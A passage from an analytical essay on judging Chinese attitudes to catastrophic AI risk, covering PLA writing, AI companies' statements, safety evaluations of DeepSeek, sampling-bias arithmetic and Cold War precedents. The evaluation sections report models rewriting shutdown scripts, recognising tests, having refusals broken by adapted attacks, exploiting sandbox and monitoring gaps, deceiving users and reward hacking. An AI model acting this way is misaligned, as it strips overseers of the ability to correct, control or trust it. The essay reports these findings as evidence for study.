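Foreigners can put questions to retired officers, which they can't do with an article in the PLA Daily. An American can ask whether "loss of control" means a jammed drone or a disobedient AI, and can also describe a crisis and ask how the Chinese side would respond. The Brookings–Tsinghua series has done both. It had been running for five years when Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima, so it may have contributed to the statement, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

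The only person with a defence background named in the public account of the Dubai round is American, so readers can't tell from it whether any Chinese officer spoke, or whether they agreed with the scientists.

Retired officers can probably explain how the PLA thinks about command better than any computer scientist, but they may not know about current weapons programmes, and those who do must keep quiet. They may feel freer to speak than serving officers, though someone in Beijing presumably still has to approve their meetings with Americans. If a retired officer told a private meeting that he feared AI would escape human control, that would be new evidence that the idea had reached the PLA, but not that the officers now buying the weapons share his fear.

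### What gets published and translated

Published military writing avoids one bias of the dialogues, because its authors mostly address other Chinese specialists and don't need relationships with foreigners. But censors and editors still influence what gets published. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he treated recommendations for improvement as indirect admissions of weakness.

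Some authors gain from describing a weakness. For example, a vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, then called for the state to fund the companies that make them. Authors exaggerate the PLA's problems when they hope for funding and understate them when they fear punishment, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive is stronger in a given article. Even authors at PLA institutions may not know about the newest systems. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that outsiders lack the systematic and reliable information needed to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

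Foreign analysts then make their own selection. Bresnick, Takagi and the RAND team all wanted to know how good the PLA's AI is or might become. None of them set out to measure how many Chinese officers fear that AI will escape control, which may partly explain why they report so little about it.

Other translators look for different things. In January 2025 the PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which someone later translated, with AI assistance, for LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI catastrophe. The newspaper's editors check that articles fit military and Party positions, so AGI is evidently an acceptable subject for the paper's readers, mainly serving soldiers and armed police. But the article belongs to a column on AI warfare that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. A translator interested in drone tactics and one interested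 in AGI could both translate accurately from that column and give English readers very different impressions of the PLA.

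## What do Chinese AI companies say and do about catastrophic risk?

Chinese AI companies, like the PLA, would have to carry out much of what the dialogue participants recommend, but they attend the dialogues almost as rarely as the PLA does. Their leaders speak about advanced AI mostly to investors, customers and reporters, who usually want to hear about growth. Their public statements therefore probably overrepresent confidence, just as the dialogues overrepresent concern.

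### DeepSeek's founder and his investors

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, gave the fullest account of a Chinese developer's plans at a private meeting with investors in May 2026. The meeting lasted almost four hours, and a transcript spread online in July. Huxiu published the transcript as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's talk, from a WeChat group"), warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that software had transcribed the recording without separating the speakers. An institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript to the National Business Daily, according to 李 and 温's *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026) ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about for three hours and 44 minutes behind closed doors?"). The gist is therefore probably right, but individual phrases may be wrong.

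Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase. Last year's step was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and this year's is agents. Next he wants continual learning, in which models keep learning after training. He expects that to lead to a "singularity", when a model can do everything people can and will research and build its own successor. The last step is robots that do housework and look after the elderly.

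Liang expects recursive self-improvement and is working towards it. The IDAIS signatories had proposed a red line against AI that improves itself autonomously, which is a step in Liang's plan. None of the ten themes in 李 and 温's summary of his talk is about safety, nor are any of the five headings in Huxiu's outline. Business editors wrote both summaries and could have left out a passing remark about danger. But if Liang had told his investors that the singularity frightened him, somebody would surely have put that in a headline.

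*DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) highlights Liang's praise of "restraint", by which he meant restraint in making money. English readers of the safety literature might mistake this for caution about dangerous AI. Liang prices DeepSeek's services to recover the cost of the hardware in ten months, gives the models away and ignores side products, because he thinks history will discard any company that tries to keep the gains from AI for itself. He also thinks this restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI.

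The transcript doesn't fit some common generalisations about China either. Zilan Qian, whose essay Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robotics and feedback from the physical world. Liang expects the software singularity to come first and the robots after it. In July Graylin and colleagues reported from Shanghai that DeepSeek was moving towards multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, because it considered them a prerequisite for AGI. Two months earlier Liang had treated them as a component to develop when needed. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, but an analyst with only one of these accounts would have no reason to doubt it.

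### Did Liang issue a warning later?

In October, Thorbecke (2026) told newspaper readers in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a DeepSeek paper co-written by Liang "bluntly warns" that agents can be untrustworthy. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, the paper in question (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), describes the system in which DeepSeek trains its agents. The system creates sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments where a model can run programs without affecting anything else. One unit of the system serves about three million sandboxes a day.

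Huang and colleagues list "Agent execution is untrustworthy" as the sixth of seven engineering problems, explaining that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or disrupt other jobs on the same machines. Liang is listed last among more than a hundred authors. The passage describes a maintenance problem and is hardly a warning about catastrophe comparable to Andrew Yao's speeches, which concern human extinction.

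Still, the paper is useful evidence of the problems DeepSeek's engineers deal with. They designed the system partly to limit reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They let the sandboxes reach the company's trusted servers only through a single gateway. Any defence against loss of control would need this kind of containment, even if DeepSeek built it mainly to stop agents from ruining its training runs.

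DeepSeek took a more consequential step on 3 December 2026, when it announced that it would set criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). In May Liang had said that even DeepSeek's strongest future models would be open. The signatories of the London IDAIS statement had asked for release thresholds of roughly this kind, especially for open-weight models. DeepSeek was absent from the IDAIS lists but was now moving towards one of the signatories' most burdensome demands.

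DeepSeek's reasons for the plan are harder to establish. The News International connects it with fears of broad harm to society, but Graylin and colleagues point to reports from July that the Chinese authorities had met technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable models. Until DeepSeek publishes its criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the plan is a safety measure or an export control. Criteria based on what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, would suggest a safety measure, while criteria based on where the user lives would suggest a state export control.

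### Huawei, Alibaba and Moonshot

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has made the best-known comment on risk by a Chinese technology executive. He was answering reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September, five days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports him saying that because American developers have so much more computing power, they might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too.

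Huawei released its own Chinese record of the session on 5 October, so readers can compare the two versions. The technology site IT之家 summarises the Chinese record in *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) ("Huawei's Xu Zhijun responds to American peers' calls to slow AI development"). Xu appears slightly more definite in Chinese, saying that developers need to speed up. He adds that they might then feel the way the American companies do, and that people must at least make sure AI serves good and not evil. Both versions include his call to balance development and risk, so Huawei doesn't seem to have presented its chairman as more worried to foreigners than to its domestic market.

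*'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise, and Liang's remarks to his investors also give it some support. Liang said that the biggest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, that the biggest Chinese ones use only tens of billions, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of the larger size. But Xu's conclusion is odd. If the danger is that people lose control of a sufficiently capable AI, racing to the point where they can feel that danger is a poor way to find out about it. Huawei is also the main Chinese supplier of the equipment that faster development would require, although Xu said the same day that it couldn't meet existing demand.

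IT之家 reported Xu's remarks alongside those of Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, who had said that nobody in China talks about an AI apocalypse. But Zhong Yan had written about one on *Qiushi*'s website in July. Huang opposes new AI safety rules and would benefit from faster development, and foreigners have no more reason to rely on his impression of China than on a dialogue participant's.

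Leaders of the companies that make the models tend to discuss AGI as an ambition. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told customers and developers in Hangzhou in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot lists AGI and globalisation as its goals, and that other companies talk on their earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement. Executives on earnings calls want the share price to rise, so they may be exaggerating.

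Judging by these statements, the dialogue participants are not unusual in taking AGI seriously. In 2024, Gao Wen sounded more doubtful about its arrival than Wu did a year later. Unlike most of these executives, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang talk about what could go wrong.

### What the companies promised

Of the major developers, Zhipu has the closest links to the dialogues. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, has signed an IDAIS statement, and the company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework by February 2025 describing which risks they considered intolerable and how they would avoid them. More than six months after the deadline, AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had kept the commitments, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

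The domestic pledge of December 2024 closely followed the Seoul text. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among the 17 companies that signed it through an industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Companies renewed the pledge in Shanghai the following July, adding slightly more about frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was not among them.

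In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had been testing its models for frontier risks and keeping the results to itself. If that is right, DeepSeek was doing some of the work even though it had dropped out of the pledge, while Zhipu had signed in Seoul without publishing what it promised. IDAIS signatures call for the same caution, because they show what someone is willing to endorse but little about what nearby laboratories do.

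Independent ratings depend on disclosure as well. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and put Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the D range, along with the American companies Meta and xAI. The institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, judged companies largely on what they had published or told it. A developer that tests in secret scores badly on such an index, perhaps deservedly, because outsiders can't check its work. But the grades measure openness about safety better than they measure what company leaders fear, and they predate the outside tests of late 2026.

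### What the tests found

DeepSeek paid for the most detailed of these tests. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) reported results for the August version of DeepSeek's main model in five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia also tested the previous version, from April, and three rival models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI.

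In all five areas the model was less dangerous than the most capable open and closed models. It showed little ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods. But when the testers ran it without extra safeguards, it rewrote its shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with safeguards. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting this result, because the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test and could behave differently in ordinary use.

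Attackers could also undo much of the protection. When testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had already called the model's safeguards brittle. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported similar findings from a Chinese safety group, which found that the model had better controls than before but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

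Concordia's staff designed the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not change or block the findings, and the two sides had agreed the fee in advance. These are good terms, though a company that dislikes its results can still hire another evaluator next time. The timing was less impressive, because the assessment appeared about three months after the version it covers, too late to delay the release. Tencent did better on timing. Stan reports that it had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release.

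It also matters who ran the tests. Concordia helps to arrange dialogues, and its founder, Brian Tse, is one of the assessment's five authors. FAR.AI publishes a page on IDAIS. Much of the best evidence about DeepSeek's conduct therefore still comes through people with ties to the dialogues. Their measurements deserve more trust than their impressions would, because a sceptic can download V4 Pro and repeat many of the tests.

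The results also weaken Xu's argument. The misbehaviour that alarms Americans has already turned up in Chinese models, even though they may well lag behind in capability. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) cites research documents and experts who describe Chinese-powered agents deceiving users, getting round restrictions and concealing failures. According to Thorbecke, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test by an American firm. Chinese developers can look for such risks in the models they already have, without speeding up first.

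### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models, but it is a state-backed research institute, not a company. Western writers sometimes cite its work as proof that Chinese developers take frontier risk seriously. The risk management framework the laboratory published with Concordia in July 2025 sorts models into three zones. Developers may release green-zone models as usual, must add safeguards to yellow-zone models, and should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. When the laboratory applied its own method to recent Chinese and foreign models, it put none in the red zone.

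The framework is more specific than anything in the domestic pledge, because a reader can check whether a given model has crossed a line. But it binds nobody else. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the report by Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal power to demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Zhipu, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds models that compete with those it might judge. An analyst who counts the framework as evidence about Chinese industry will think the industry considerably more careful than its own publications suggest.

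### Why don't company leaders say more?

Perhaps they aren't worried. Graylin found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and give little priority to loss of control. They also described AGI to him as AI "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. Someone who expects AGI to do only that has little reason to fear a takeover. But Liang and Wu both expect AI to go further and build its own successors, and it is hard to believe that neither has considered the consequences.

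Political caution could keep worried executives quiet. According to Graylin, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Bloomberg's sources said its leading AI staff need approval before going abroad. After the Foreign Ministry called American proposals for a slowdown fearmongering, no Chinese executive could safely endorse one. But political caution doesn't explain why executives say so little about the danger itself. Both the official safety framework and the Party's journal, *Qiushi*, have described it, so an executive who wanted to warn about loss of control could now quote the journal.

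Commercial pressure is a better explanation for most companies. More than 100 models were on show at the World AI Conference in 2025, and far fewer a year later, because the market had become so harsh. Few executives in that position want to tell customers that the product might resist being switched off. Yet Anthropic warned investors about existential danger in its prospectus, so candour is possible in a competitive industry. DeepSeek also fits this explanation less well, since Liang told investors that he was not trying to maximise profit and that full commercialisation was a long way off, but safety does not appear in either summary of his talk.

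Competition can also encourage testing. A growing share of Chinese developers' revenue comes from abroad, where text models earn much more than they do in China. Foreign customers may want proof that a model is safe, and an independent assessment in English is a good way to provide it. DeepSeek may therefore have paid Concordia out of real concern about safety, to attract customers, or for both reasons. The company didn't answer the South China Morning Post's questions about the decision.

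Another possible reason, Chorzempa told Thompson, is that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. That would make their silence fairly rational, since a company doesn't need to worry in public about a problem it expects others to solve. But American companies publish only part of their safety work, and their methods for guarding a model on their own servers don't protect one that anyone can download and alter. The approach would also fail if Chinese companies caught up, because they could no longer count on American companies to solve safety problems first.

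Several developers made a related argument to Graylin, that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. This may be partly right, since thorough evaluations use computing power that a company could use for training. But a company that wants more American chips would also have reason to say this to an American visitor. Concordia tested V4 Pro through an ordinary programming interface, which suggests that at least some serious testing is affordable.

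No single explanation covers all six companies. Before the autumn of 2026, commercial pressure and reliance on American research fit their behaviour best, and indifference is hard to rule out. The tests commissioned since then are evidence against complete indifference at DeepSeek and Tencent. Some of the apparent silence may also result from how foreigners search. Chinese researchers have been publishing more papers about "L5" AI, meaning a system that governs its own improvement without human intervention, and an English reader searching for "recursive self-improvement" would miss them.

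### What visitors learn from the companies

The three contributors to the Asia Society's report who attended the World AI Conference in July 2026 formed quite different impressions. Graylin spoke to people at the laboratories and concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make progress. Triolo attended safety panels and closed-door meetings, and thought China had largely settled the question of whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Ran Guo, who was interested in data and health, noticed that many practitioners think of AI governance mainly as data policy. All three may have described the people they met accurately. A delegation that visits only companies will tend to hear what Graylin heard, while one that attends the safety forum will tend to report views like Triolo's.

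Visitors can learn things from companies that joint statements leave out. Graylin ranked what his contacts wanted from the United States by how often and how strongly they raised it, and removal from American sanctions and export-control lists came first. The contacts knew he might carry the message to Washington, so their requests are much better evidence of what they want than of what they would give in return. Unflattering admissions are more credible, because a developer gains nothing by telling a foreigner that safety is mostly paperwork. Graylin's account of the developers' priorities is therefore harder to dismiss than a speech about cooperation.

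Several contacts also supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin hadn't raised the idea, so they weren't just agreeing with a guest. But endorsing a standard that doesn't exist yet commits a company to nothing, and his contacts doubted that America would honour an agreement anyway.

The companies may not have been free to answer on other subjects. Their leaders told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing open models, although news reports that month described official discussions about restricting access from abroad. He suggests that the laboratories might not have been told, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. The leaders may also have known about the discussions but been unwilling to tell a foreign visitor.

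The same doubt applies to what he learned about loss of control. Four months after he found it largely missing from laboratories' priorities, Concordia published DeepSeek-funded tests of that risk. DeepSeek may have changed its priorities after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and the argument over pacing began in September. Or its staff may already have been doing work they didn't discuss with visitors, as the 2025 report of unpublished evaluations would suggest.

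## How much can such a sample show about China?

Foreigners hear mostly from Chinese scientists who take catastrophic AI risk seriously, partly because people who don't take it seriously rarely attend dialogues about it. Some simple arithmetic shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose that a share *p* of some group is worried, and that foreigners are *k* times as likely to hear from a worried member as from an unworried one. Among the people they hear from, the worried share is then:

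*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried, and foreigners hear from half of the worried ones and a tenth of the others, so *k* is 5. They hear from ten worried researchers and eight unworried ones, and conclude that 56 per cent of researchers are worried when the true figure is 20 per cent. Nobody has lied to them, and they would still get 56 per cent if there were 10,000 researchers and they heard from the same proportions of each group.

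An outsider has to work in the other direction, from the voices to the group. This is easiest with odds, because the filter multiplies the odds of worry by *k*, and dividing by *k* reverses it. If 90 per cent of the voices are worried, their odds are nine to one. If *k* is 5, the group's odds are 1.8 to one, which means 64 per cent of the group is worried. If *k* is 20, the odds are 0.45 to one, or 31 per cent.

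| Worried share of the people heard | True share if *k* = 5 | True share if *k* = 20 | True share if *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 7% | 1% |
| 90% | 64% | 31% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 50% |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows *k* for Chinese AI researchers. But *k* could easily be large, because the filters multiply. If a worried scientist is three times as likely to accept an invitation, twice as likely to be invited again and twice as likely to appear in a newspaper afterwards, *k* is already 12.

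Joint statements are an extreme case. Only people who agree with a statement sign it, so *k* is in effect infinite and the formula can't be used to estimate how many people agree. The 25 people in China who signed the IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025 would be just as easy to find if 5 per cent of their colleagues agreed with them as if 95 per cent did. A closed meeting on military AI is more informative in this respect, because people can attend without endorsing anything.

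The distortion also depends on what "worried" means. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, 68 per cent said strong AI would pose an existential risk. If that were the true share among researchers, a *k* of 5 would raise it by about a third, to 91 per cent. Of the students surveyed in 2024, 17 per cent were worried that AI could threaten humanity, and the same *k* would triple that to 51 per cent.

### Four different conclusions

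Such a sample can most easily show that serious concern about catastrophic AI risk exists in China. One sincere scientist is enough to establish this, however strong the filter, because selection can exaggerate how common a view is but can't create the view. A sceptic would have to argue that every worried scientist was pretending, including those who wrote in Chinese years before foreigners took an interest.

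How common the concern is among Chinese researchers is another matter. Here *k* decides the answer, so the dialogues can't provide it.

Conclusions about what decision-makers think are limited by more than the size of *k*. The formula assumes that the people heard belong to the group being studied, but no serving ministry official signed any of the four statements. Outsiders can learn about officials from professors only indirectly, by finding out what the professors told the officials and whether the officials believed it.

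Predicting what the Chinese state will do from such a sample is harder still. Leaders may fear losing control of AI but refuse to slow down because they expect America to cheat, or they may accept limits in return for chips without having that fear. Even a complete record of the Politburo's private opinions would not fully show what the state will do.

Writers often start with the easiest of these conclusions to support and end up implying the hardest. A campaigner may quote Andrew Yao on human extinction, call this a promising sign, and leave readers thinking that Beijing might sign a treaty. The quotation shows that Yao is concerned, but any claim about Beijing's willingness to sign needs separate evidence.

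### Influence and numbers

A perfect random survey of Chinese AI researchers would also be a poor guide to policy. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning have both briefed the Politburo on AI, but a survey of 10,000 researchers would give them a combined weight of one in 5,000. If leaders listen to a few eminent advisers, it may matter little that most engineers in Hangzhou have never thought about superintelligence. An unrepresentative sample can therefore be a better guide to policy, as long as it includes the people with influence.

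Optimists still have to show that the participants have this influence. Xue Lan's committee work and Yao's meeting with Shanghai's party secretary are evidence of access. But leaders choose their advisers, and may promote those who already agree with them. In that case an adviser's views would match policy without having influenced it. They would still help an outsider predict policy, at least until the leaders changed their minds.

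### Would they have said it anyway?

A statement is evidence of the state's intentions only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if those intentions were different. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is open to binding limits on frontier AI. A well-known professor then calls for international cooperation on AI safety. If the professor would be 90 per cent likely to do so when Beijing is open to limits and 80 per cent likely when it isn't, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent.

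Now suppose that a ministry holds back a powerful Chinese model because testers fear losing control of it. The chance of this might be 20 per cent if Beijing is open to limits and 1 per cent if it isn't. The same observer's confidence that Beijing is open to limits should then rise from 30 to about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a rare act that requires sacrifice can outweigh many speeches.

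Beijing would welcome calls for cooperation whether it wanted a treaty or only a seat at international meetings or time for its companies to catch up. Xue's remarks about fragmented agreements are therefore weak evidence about policy, however sincerely he means them. A participant's statement is stronger evidence when it is inconvenient for the state, as when Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang endorsed release thresholds, but even this shows only that Beijing tolerated the idea.

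### Did the dialogue participants anticipate official policy?

If the participants are a good guide to the state, their concerns should later appear in official texts. This appears to have happened three times, with each version of the government's AI safety framework following an IDAIS statement about a similar danger. The dangers were self-copying AI in 2024, loss of control in 2025 and biological misuse in 2026.

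The order of events is only weak evidence that the participants influenced the framework. All three versions came out in September, so anything the participants say in spring or summer will precede one. The 2025 version came only two months after the Shanghai statement, which left little time for a foreign-facing text to change an official document that many people must approve. The framework could also have influenced the statement, since the first version came out ten months before it.

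Common causes could explain why Chinese scientists and officials express similar views. Both groups read the same foreign research, saw the release of ChatGPT and, in July 2026, learned of the break-in by OpenAI's models. The participants' views might therefore help predict official ones even if no official ever listened to them, just as a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. But an outsider who wants to use Yao to persuade Beijing needs him to have influence there.

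One way to separate these explanations is to look for ideas that appear in only one of the possible sources. The framework's warning about self-aware AI is closer to the 2021 paper that Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun co-signed than to the IDAIS red lines. This suggests that at least part of the framework came from Chinese engineering circles, though a single idea is weak evidence.

The participants look less successful when judged by what the government has done. The framework is guidance, so it does not forbid anyone to build the self-improving systems that the signatories want to ban, and the Foreign Ministry has rejected American calls for a slowdown. Chinese courts and regulators have acted on lost jobs, driverless cars and chatbot companions, which someone who followed only the IDAIS statements would hardly have expected. A fair test would list everything the participants asked for and record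 what happened to each request. The successes above were found by picking out official sentences that resemble the participants' warnings, a method that leaves out the requests that went unmet.

### Soviet doctors and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In some Cold War cases, outsiders eventually learned whether the scientists they met had given them an accurate picture. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, US intelligence analysts quickly rejected this explanation and thought that spores had accidentally escaped into the air. The city had a military microbiology laboratory, and the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so a leak could mean that it was violating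 the treaty.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the intelligence for the CIA, wanted to visit the city. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, an interview he gave in his nineties, he recalls a Soviet health official replying that he had already gone there himself "to save you the trouble". Meselson then got a meeting through Pugwash with four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak, held in Moscow in August 1986. In April 1988, two of them and a colleague repeated their account to more than 200 medical scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

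They told a detailed story, giving the number of patients admitted each day, counting 96 cases and 64 deaths, and showing photographs from autopsies. They traced the infection to a 29-ton batch of bone meal from a plant outside the city, which farmers had fed to their animals. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published that September, Meselson called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prizewinner who had made his own trip to Moscow, had judged it "very likely to be true", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

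The account was false. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson's own research confirmed it. A Russian member of parliament had obtained a list of victims' names and addresses from the KGB. Meselson's wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, used it to visit the bereaved families and ask where the dead had worked. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the city's southern limit, parallel to the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The sick livestock in the doctors' story were real, but they had died further along the same line.

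Selection contributed to the mistake. The Soviet authorities decided which doctors the Americans met and kept the meetings in Moscow. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, saw at once from the timing and pattern of cases that the source was airborne, and he later said that he and his colleagues knew the official account was "utter nonsense". A random sample of the city's health workers might have included him, although telling an American what he knew would have been very risky. Repeating the presentation in three American cities added almost no evidence, because the same delegation gave the same account each time.

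Meselson says he should have made it clearer in 1988 that he was relaying the Soviet account without necessarily believing it. That concedes too little to his critics, since the article also said that further Soviet information might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" of a natural outbreak. The Soviet doctors fooled him, but he was not careless, and he had scientific reasons to take their account seriously. Patients had fallen ill over about six weeks, while textbooks gave an incubation period of only five to seven days, so infected meat seemed a better explanation than a passing cloud.

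The comparison with AI has limits. The Soviet doctors were describing an event that their government wanted to hide, whereas Yao's warnings about superintelligence are opinions about a general danger, with arguments that foreigners can assess. The parallel would be much closer if a Chinese scientist assured participants in a dialogue that no Chinese laboratory had ever lost control of a model, or that the PLA had no secret programme. In that case, the scientist's detail and professional standing should count for little unless outsiders can examine the records or visit the laboratory.

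The US government's suspicion about Sverdlovsk was correct, but it was no substitute for evidence. The US also accused the Soviet Union of using toxins as weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the journal that published Meselson's article considered that accusation largely discredited.

### Chinese weapons scientists and the nuclear test ban

A more encouraging case comes from China itself, where in 1988 Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist advising Beijing on a particle accelerator, tried to start a dialogue on nuclear arms control. Zuoyue Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, tells the story from Panofsky's diary and later Chinese memoirs. About 30 people came to the first meeting in Beijing that May, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the nuclear weapons project and the man whose approval mattered most, did not attend.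 Panofsky met him for lunch the next day only because they had a mutual friend, the Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee. This personal contact led Panofsky to someone a random sample of Chinese scientists would probably have missed.

The Chinese participants were not independent. When a smaller group met an American delegation in October, its members reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express. Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission to open the dialogue. All the members of the permanent Chinese group he set up in 1991 were government employees.

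Outsiders learned about the nightly instructions from a memoir published in 2012, 24 years after the meeting. There is no public evidence that anyone coaches the AI dialogue participants in this way, but the Americans at the 1988 meeting might also have said they had no evidence of coaching.

The coached conversations were still informative. In October several Chinese participants told the Americans privately that Beijing had softened its conditions for joining arms-control talks, which until then had included deep cuts by the superpowers. Their government evidently wanted, or at least allowed, the Americans to know this, whereas in the Sverdlovsk case the Soviet government had something to hide. State-approved statements are poor evidence of what scientists privately think, but they can be good evidence of what the state is prepared to discuss.

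In May 1988 one Chinese participant said China would prefer a quota of nuclear tests to a complete ban, because it needed to check that its weapons worked. As a forecast, this was wrong, since China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty eight years later. Zhu sounded more promising in California in 1991, when he said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. But after the United States proposed a test ban in 1992, he and his colleagues persuaded Beijing to test faster before the ban arrived.

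The best forecast came from Zou Yunhua, a military officer and Zhu's assistant, who had attended both meetings in 1988. In January 1994 she wrote in a Chinese journal that a comprehensive ban was "an inevitable development". Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call this prescient, but they also suspect that China's leaders had decided in principle to sign by 1993 or earlier. Zou may have known of this decision, which would make her article less impressive as a prediction but more useful to foreign readers.

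Gill and Medeiros describe an argument in Beijing roughly between the PLA and the weapons laboratories, which said that China was "not technically ready", and the Foreign Ministry, which argued that signing would improve China's image and serve its long-term interests. Pressure also came from abroad. Japan suspended grants to China after a test in 1995, and protesters gathered outside Chinese embassies in Central Asia. The leadership sided with the Foreign Ministry.

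The Americans had therefore spent years talking to the institution that lost the argument. The weapons scientists they met had far more authority than anyone who signs the IDAIS statements, but their sample didn't include the ministry that prevailed. The AI dialogues could have the same gap. Even if Yao and Xue accurately describe what China's leading scientists want, the internet regulator or the planning commission may decide the matter for its own reasons.

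China's behaviour was also hard to interpret. It carried out six nuclear tests between June 1994 and July 1996, more than double its usual pace. A government that meant to sign the treaty had more reason to hurry than one that intended to go on testing for decades, but many foreigners must have taken the tests as a sign of contempt for the treaty. Beijing announced a moratorium on 29 July 1996, hours after the last test. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* explains that China had announced during the talks that it would suspend testing, partly to raise other countries' confidence that it would sign. Halting the tests was a sacrifice, and outsiders can learn more from acts of that kind than from speeches.

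It is unclear how much the dialogue contributed. Richard Garwin, an American participant, counted China's signature among its achievements. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped persuade Beijing to give up its claim to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. But the Chinese physicist who had argued with him about these explosions said he had changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause. Wang thinks the talks may have helped, but that nobody can measure their effect while Chinese archives remain largely closed. Gill and Medeiros found that Beijing justified its decision by national interest and showed little sign of having adopted the Americans' way of thinking.

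A signature also doesn't show what a state does afterwards. In February 2026 a US official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020. Batool reports in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that the treaty's monitoring organisation had detected nothing consistent with one. Neither side had to rely on what Chinese physicists said, because a worldwide network of instruments monitors for nuclear tests, but no comparable network exists for AI.

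Historians are also more likely to study a dialogue that ended in a treaty than one that ended in nothing, so the test ban example probably makes such meetings look more useful than they usually are.

### China and climate change

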